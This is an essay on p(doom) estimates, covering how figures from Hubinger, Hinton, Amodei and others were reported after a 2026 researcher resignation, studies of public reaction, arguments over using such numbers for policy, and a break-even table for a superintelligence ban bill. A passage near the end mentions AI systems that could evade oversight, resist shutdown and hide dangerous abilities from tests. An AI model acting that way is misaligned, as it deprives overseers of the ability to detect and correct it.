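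Ranking people by p(doom) can also hide agreement between them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, said on Doom Debates that his p(doom) was about 12 percent and that the chance of extinction by 2050 was at least 9 percent, according to a listener who wrote about it. The listener's figures were 60 and 10 percent. On a list of p(doom)s, the listener would seem five times as worried as Buterin, but their estimates for extinction by 2050 are almost the same. They disagree about what happens after 2050 and about disasters short of extinction. Extinction by 2050 accounts for at least three-quarters of Buterin's p(doom) (9 ÷ 12) and a sixth of the listener's.

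Near 100 percent, small differences between estimates can hide large differences in belief. Axios puts Roman Yampolskiy's estimate at 99.99 percent, while other sources put it at 99 percent. The higher figure leaves humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance, compared with 1 in 100 for the lower one.

Wikipedia's *P(doom)* warns that people making these predictions have different outcomes in mind. International Business Times Australia, by contrast, lists Hinton's 10 percent, Hubinger's figure, Amodei's range and Yudkowsky's near-certainty and calls them "different numbers on the same claim", namely that "the default trajectory is not safe". All four men would probably accept that claim, but their numbers estimate other things. One is about everyone dying within a decade, another is about civilisational catastrophe with no date, and Yudkowsky's assumes that somebody builds superhuman AI.

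A forum member who compared a survey's results with about ten earlier estimates made the comparison clearer by adding a note in brackets after half of them. One estimate covered only the years before 2070 and a single type of scenario, another covered the next hundred years, and a third covered only extinction. The member still advised readers to take the comparison with "oodles of salt", but the notes helped them see why.

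### The week of 8 September 2026

Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation in seven posts on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Californian time. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of what he wrote. He accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He gave no percentage in the posts, but said that those developing AI sincerely thought it could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

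His complaint was narrower than many summaries of it. As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake. He said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He was optimistic that American labs could agree to slow down together, though he thought that preventing a global race might require costly steps such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

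Hubinger replied within hours that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and then wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". The change from "we" to "I" is important because he claimed to speak for colleagues about the possibility, but only for himself about the number. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. In a further post he said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI systems.

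The next day, Axios published explainers and Hinton appeared on Newsnight. Axios had reported 110 million views, and by 10 September Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gave 169 million on 13 September, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) gave more than 170 million "within days". The figures differ because they were taken on different dates while the count was rising. They count views, so the number of viewers is certainly smaller.

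Amodei joined the debate by the end of the week. paddo quotes him as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and says he then published a plan to keep building. Klainerman, a mathematician, writes that Amodei called for slowing the development of the most advanced models. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a company can keep building at a slower pace.

Hubinger's words were short, public and easy to copy, and reporters mostly copied them correctly. The changes were mainly in the sentences around the quotation:

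- His job grew. Hindustan Times found "team lead" on his LinkedIn profile, Fortune called him Anthropic's head of alignment, and Stanciuc called him a serving executive.
- He lost the job altogether in Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026), where he is a "former Anthropic employee". The South African site seems to have confused him with Coxon. The mistake removes what made his reply so striking, which was that he still worked there.
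- The deadline moved in both directions. paddo's summary has Hubinger's estimate as "over 10% this decade". TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*, from Turkey, did the reverse with Coxon, whose "by the end of the decade" becomes "within 10 years".
- The estimate began to sound like a measurement. The headline of FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* gives the chance to AI, as though it were a property of the technology. The article also moves Coxon's posts from Tuesday to Sunday.

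Accurate summaries were not longer than the others. Gulf Daily News reported in two sentences that Hubinger "believes" there is a greater than 10 percent chance, that he considers the risk from existing models low, and that he fears what the technology might become. It also pointed out that he hadn't explained how AI would kill everyone.

The sceptics in a CNN report that Scripps News carried the following week complained mainly about that omission. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, said an AI-designed plague is harder to make than it sounds, because assembling a virus depends on getting the sequence, temperature and order of steps exactly right. Soares answered that the details didn't matter, because a sufficiently advanced AI would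 find methods that people can't imagine.

Khlaaf has a point about the number. If humanity is alive and well in September 2036, Hubinger can say that he had thought this nearly 90 percent likely, and the outcome will favour a forecast of zero risk over his by a ratio of only about 10 to 9. Xing's argument is more limited. It is a good reason to lower the probability of one route to extinction, and anyone who estimated p(doom) route by route should lower their total accordingly. It has less force against someone who made an overall guess without saying how much of it was for viruses, though being harder to rebut is hardly a reason to prefer such a guess.

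Klainerman calls predictions that AI "will soon kill us all" irresponsible. That would be a fair description of the view of Soares, who told CNN that extinction was the most likely outcome. But someone could hold Hubinger's estimate and still think humanity is nearly nine times as likely to survive the decade as not.

Other critics focused on why Anthropic's staff would say such things. The company was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and according to Axios many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a communications disaster or calculated "fear marketing". Such marketing would work by suggesting that a product powerful enough to end the world must be worth buying. The Los Angeles Times reported another version, in which the big companies talk up the danger to attract regulation that would keep smaller competitors out. Cal Newport,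 a computer scientist who writes about technology, treated the reply as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Describing a danger isn't the same as making a threat, though Newport may be right to be angry with a company that builds what its own staff fear.

Coxon had anticipated the charge, writing that "this is not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both men were describing conversations that outsiders can't check. The dates are better evidence against the charge, because Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent had been public for about three years before the share sale. Hubinger's reply is also an unlikely sales pitch, since few companies would choose to tell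 investors that they have no plan for their biggest problem.

So the individuals were probably sincere, but the company could still have benefited. The warnings didn't scare investors away, and in November Anthropic's value rose above $2 trillion in the offering. Kennedy (2026) wrote in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* that the new shareholders would have only themselves to blame if the bubble burst, since Amodei had warned them. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, told her he was pleased that Anthropic was talking about the dangers of its own technology. Sincerity also doesn't make the 10 percent more accurate, since a researcher can honestly believe a bad estimate, just as a company could in principle publish a good one to sell shares.

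## How the figures are used and whether they should guide policy

People keep quoting doom figures long after they were news because the figures are useful. Campaigners quote them to show that insiders are worried, and legislators quote them to explain why they want hearings and laws. Company staff offer their own estimates as a sign of candour, while critics treat the same numbers as evidence of hype. These uses require only a number and a name, so the first details to be dropped are usually what event the estimate refers to, by when, and under what conditions.

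### What each user gains and leaves out

In its petition *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Americans could sign in autumn 2026, the environmental group Food & Water Watch writes that "top AI scientists" give AI "a greater than 10% chance of wiping out humanity". The wording points to Hubinger, who spoke only for himself and meant the next ten years. The plural is defensible, since Hinton called the same figure not unreasonable. But the group also left out that Hubinger considers present models a low risk and worries about superintelligence. This omission weakens the petition, because his worry about superintelligence connects his number to the ban.

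Senator Bernie Sanders, who sponsored the bill with Representative Greg Casar, has used such figures to open a discussion. At a panel on Capitol Hill around the end of April 2026, he asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. According to the transcript in Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, the Chinese AI expert Zeng Yi began his answer with "I should agree", which could refer to the number or only to the worry behind it. In September Sanders invited Hinton, Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra to an hour-long private briefing for senators of both parties, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, gave Hinton's figure as the chance of extinction within three decades, a deadline Sanders did not mention in April.

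A number from a Nobel laureate gives a senator a reason to hold a hearing now about a danger that nobody can yet see. Hubinger's number can't have prompted the bill, though, because *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, is dated 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Casar then used the researchers' warnings to press for a vote, writing, as Common Dreams reported, "This is an emergency." Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September with a press release that contained no probability. In the release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Sanders says that scientists "have been clear" that AI is an existential threat, but a scientist who puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent is mainly expressing uncertainty.

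Officials can also understand a figure differently from the researchers who use it. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that they would reserve the term for people whose p(doom) is about a thousandth of hers, or 0.015 percent.

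An AI company employee who gives a figure like Hubinger's 10 percent can warn the public and still explain why he works there, since he thinks humanity will probably survive. But the figure doesn't measure how much of the risk his own company adds. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, Hubinger's estimate might change to 9 or 11 percent, and that difference would be more useful to a regulator than the estimate itself.

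Some employees have backed the bill without giving a figure. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, as calling an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. The most likely of several outcomes can have a probability well below 50 percent, though the phrase sounds like more than that.

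Critics can easily attack a figure that has no visible method behind it. Van Erven, who took part in AI Impacts' survey and regretted it, told Scientific American in early 2024 that people were using such "vague, hyped-up notions" as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (April 2026) compared AI companies with the cigarette makers of the 1950s, who responded to damaging evidence by asking for more research. He says AI companies flood the debate with potential future risks.

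This account fits chief executives better than it fits the other people who produce the figures. Hinton quit Google so that he could speak more freely, and AI Impacts thinks its survey under-represents researchers at the leading companies. Critics who attack only the headline number miss evidence that would help them, such as the fact that a quarter of respondents in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of zero.

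### What the numbers do to an audience

Campaigners and critics both assume that doom figures move the public. The evidence for this is thin, and most of it concerns arguments or headlines about extinction rather than the figures themselves.

The Harvard lecture of March 2026 changed some minds, but it involved an hour of argument. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him for about 35, raising counterarguments he had gathered beforehand. The audience asked questions for another 13. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 chose the same range of probabilities each time, 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

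The abstract of *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives the audience's median p(doom) as 50 percent before the lecture and 70 percent after it. Those medians are the midpoints of two neighbouring ranges, and the median moved up a whole range when only a third of the audience had raised their answers, much as AI Impacts' median jumped from 5 to 10 percent. A reporter could still truthfully write that the audience's p(doom) jumped 20 points in an hour.

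Even the rise of six points may overstate the effect. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much people's answers would have changed after an hour spent on something else. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience was self-selected and that some people may have felt pressure to raise their estimates afterwards. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If unpersuaded listeners were more likely to skip the second, the average rise across the whole room was smaller. Soares, who gave the talk, was also one of the study's two authors. *Paper Summary: The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* describes a study that also lacked an unexposed comparison group, since all its participants answered questions before and after seeing news articles or videos.

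The closest thing to a test of expert probabilities is an informal poll of about 570 Americans. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes asking people for their p(doom), showing them one of eleven arguments, and asking again. One of the arguments was a decoy saying only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. In the main round, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percent.

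The argument from expert opinion did worst, behind even the one about music. This surprised the organisers, since people constantly use it in public. A reader suggested that the experts' number may have pulled participants' estimates down. The text mentioned experts who put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction, but the participants' own median was 11 percent and their mean 24. If so, campaigners who quote the median researcher's estimate to the public may be reassuring people.

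With about 45 people per argument, the ranking could easily be due to chance, and the organisers call the poll "small and scrappy". They also found that people gave lower estimates when they chose from ranges than when they typed a number. In an earlier round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate and 7 raised it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used a much larger set of experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, to test the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, about either extinction, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. In the two experiments that measured it, headlines about extinction raised people's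 rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, and people rated those harms as more likely than extinction whichever headlines they had seen. In one experiment, people who saw the extinction headlines thought present harms would be less serious, but this effect did not appear in the next, larger experiment.

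Hoes and Gilardi's experiment counts against van Erven's smokescreen argument as far as public opinion goes, but it can't show whether legislators or research funders have turned away from present harms. It also varied the subject of the headlines, not the size of the risk. An experiment in which some people saw a figure of 1 percent and others 10 percent would be more useful here.

Worry about AI also does not necessarily lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the worst theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential.

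SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) argues that the warnings of September 2026 raised the public's fear without changing its behaviour, but its evidence doesn't show either. In October 2025, 53 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In the week after Coxon's posts, 63 percent told another pollster that they saw at least a moderate risk of it. These results don't show a rise, because people can see a moderate risk of an event they consider unlikely. The evidence that behaviour didn't change includes a London protest that drew only about 300 people and a Gallup survey of national worries that didn't list AI, but both date from before the warnings.

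### The case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine. So they ask how a forecaster could justify a probability of extinction to a sceptic. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity.

Insurers can base their estimates on comparable past cases, which statisticians call a reference class. For car accidents, choosing different cases might change the estimate by 20 percent, which an insurer can tolerate. Forecasters estimating the risk of extinction by AI have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligence or to lose control of it.

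A tested model can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and politics, and the academic literature appears not to have supplied one. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found in them bold claims, often without support, and speculative calculations of tipping points, according to the abstract published by the research institute Human-IST.

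A forecaster's past record is weak evidence of how well they estimate very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never goes below 1 percent and so reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. To be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster scores better, someone would have to check about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

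These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events. If they predicted the same events, as people in a tournament do, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either rule, which is still far more than one person is likely to make. A good record on elections therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks.

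The estimates vary widely because there is nothing to check them against. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less, even after months of trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor also think the figures are probably too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it. They leave out reasons forecasters might guess too low, arguing that anyone who wants to restrict freedom has the burden of proof.

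Khlaaf's demand for falsifiable claims is stricter than Narayanan and Kapoor's standard. They would accept a tested model of AI risk, but a forecast of extinction can't be confirmed in time to be of use. Xing, another sceptic in the Scripps News report, wants a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences before anyone legislates. He points out that blueprints for chemical weapons are openly available online, yet the weapons are rare because laws and policing control the supply of materials. That is a good reason to doubt one route to extinction, and also a reason to think regulation works.

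### The case for using them

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked whether uncertainty about the risk weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and promise to argue for this later. But if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they could know that a policy raises it. Khlaaf's test has the same problem, because "the risk is negligible" is no easier to falsify than "the risk is 10 percent", and a government that does nothing is relying on something like the first claim.

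Grace argues that every policy on AI already contains a guess, but she writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that people should often respond to the forecasts with urgent, more dedicated analysis instead of acting on the exact numbers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take the survey because he thought it asked how much to worry. He also told Scientific American that somebody should fund careful research into each risk and benefit.

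Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone needs numbers just to show that experts worry. They disagree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement but prefer its bluntness. The statement reached politicians without giving a percentage, and Bareis and colleagues note that a speech to the European Parliament echoed its phrase "risk of extinction". But a list of signatures shows only who was willing to sign. A survey also reaches people who would have refused, so it can show that some researchers worry and others don't.

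Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argued in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities are useful even for rare and distant events and can inform policy. One reason, according to the forum's automatic summary, is that forecasts show who consistently predicts AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for nearer events, such as effects on the labour market. The dispute is over whether skill at forecasting those events carries over to forecasting extinction.

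The philosopher Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100. The engineers had no large trials to rely on either, but their estimate was far closer, since two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster. For a technology that could kill everybody, Price suggests the standard of commercial aviation, which is about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

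The comparison with AI is imperfect, though. The engineers who warned against the launch worked for the supplier, Thiokol, and had designed the part that failed, whereas nobody has designed a superintelligence. Price admits this. He also considers the objection that his principle would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster, and replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor call those probabilities guesses, so his reply won't persuade anyone who agrees with them.

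The two sides disagree about who has the burden of proof, which more accurate surveys wouldn't settle. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts hospitals with courts. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is worse, while courts let some guilty people go, because convicting the innocent is worse. Price applies the emergency room standard to AI, so those who dismiss the danger must show that they are right. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the court standard, since the government would be restricting people who have done nothing wrong.

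### From 0.1 percent to 10 percent

On the blog of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a doctoral researcher who studies AI risk wrote that people care about p(doom) only because of the decisions it might change, so the first step is to work out the probability at which each decision would change.

Sanders's bill offers a convenient example, because it combines cheap measures with very expensive ones. It would have a new federal department monitor advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, pause the development of such systems until safety rules exist, and ban superintelligence permanently. Suppose AI would otherwise kill all 8.3 billion people with probability p, and a measure removes a share r of that risk. Then:

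lives saved on average = p × r × 8.3 billion

A measure is worth taking if this exceeds its cost. The cost can also be stated in lives, such as those lost because new medicines arrive later. The costs and the values of r in the table are invented.

| Measure | Cost in lives | Share of risk removed | Saved on average if p is 0.1% | Saved on average if p is 10% | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
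| Monitoring | 10,000 | 1% | 83,000 | 8.3 million | 0.012% |
| One-year pause | 5 million | 10% | 830,000 | 83 million | 0.6% |
| Permanent ban | 500 million | 80% | 6.6 million | 664 million | 7.5% |

Monitoring passes at both 0.1 and 10 percent. The pause and the ban fail at 0.1 percent and pass at 10 percent, so the estimate matters a great deal for those two policies. But two people who put the risk at 1 and 10 percent would both choose the pause, so their disagreement would matter only if they were also considering the ban.

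Other decisions don't depend on p(doom). The department would also make companies remove an AI system's ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. That could be worth doing even if the chance of extinction were zero, because such attacks do harm anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies of this kind, which help even if the risk is negligible. The reader who objected to their essay agreed, but asked that the policies also be good if the risk is high. Under Price's principle, a government should take the danger seriously at both ends of the range, since even 0.1 percent is 10,000 times his aviation standard, but the principle doesn't determine which measures to adopt.

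The answer can depend as much on r as on p. If the ban removed only half of the risk, because another country might build superintelligence anyway, its break-even point would rise to 12 percent and the ban would fail at both probabilities. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions make extinction more likely, r is negative. No p(doom) could then justify the ban, and a higher one would make it a worse idea. Surveys that ask only for the probability of doom do not measure r.

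The ban's break-even point also depends on the size of the loss, and some people include everyone who might ever be born. If that made the loss a thousand times larger and the costs stayed the same, the break-even point would fall from 7.5 to 0.0075 percent, and the calculation would favour the ban even with a very sceptical estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

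People also can't simply use a published figure for p, because the formula needs the risk without the measure, while people usually estimate what they expect to happen, including whatever governments do about it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated this with an asteroid. If everyone were certain that engineers would deflect it, the probability of extinction would be about zero, but the engineers would still need to deflect it. Christiano estimated a 15 percent chance of AI takeover with the efforts he expected and about 50 percent with none. Hubinger hasn't said whether his 10 percent takes such efforts into account.

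Monitoring can also replace some of the guessing. Axios reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at things like long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. A government could commit now to pausing development if tests found these abilities, which would meet at least part of Xing's demand for measurable evidence. But the tests could miss them, since a system that is good at hiding its actions may also be good at hiding that ability.

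A senator who puts the risk at 0.1 percent could reasonably support the monitoring but oppose the pause and the ban. Sanders and Casar put all three in one bill, so unless somebody amends it, that senator has to accept or reject them together.
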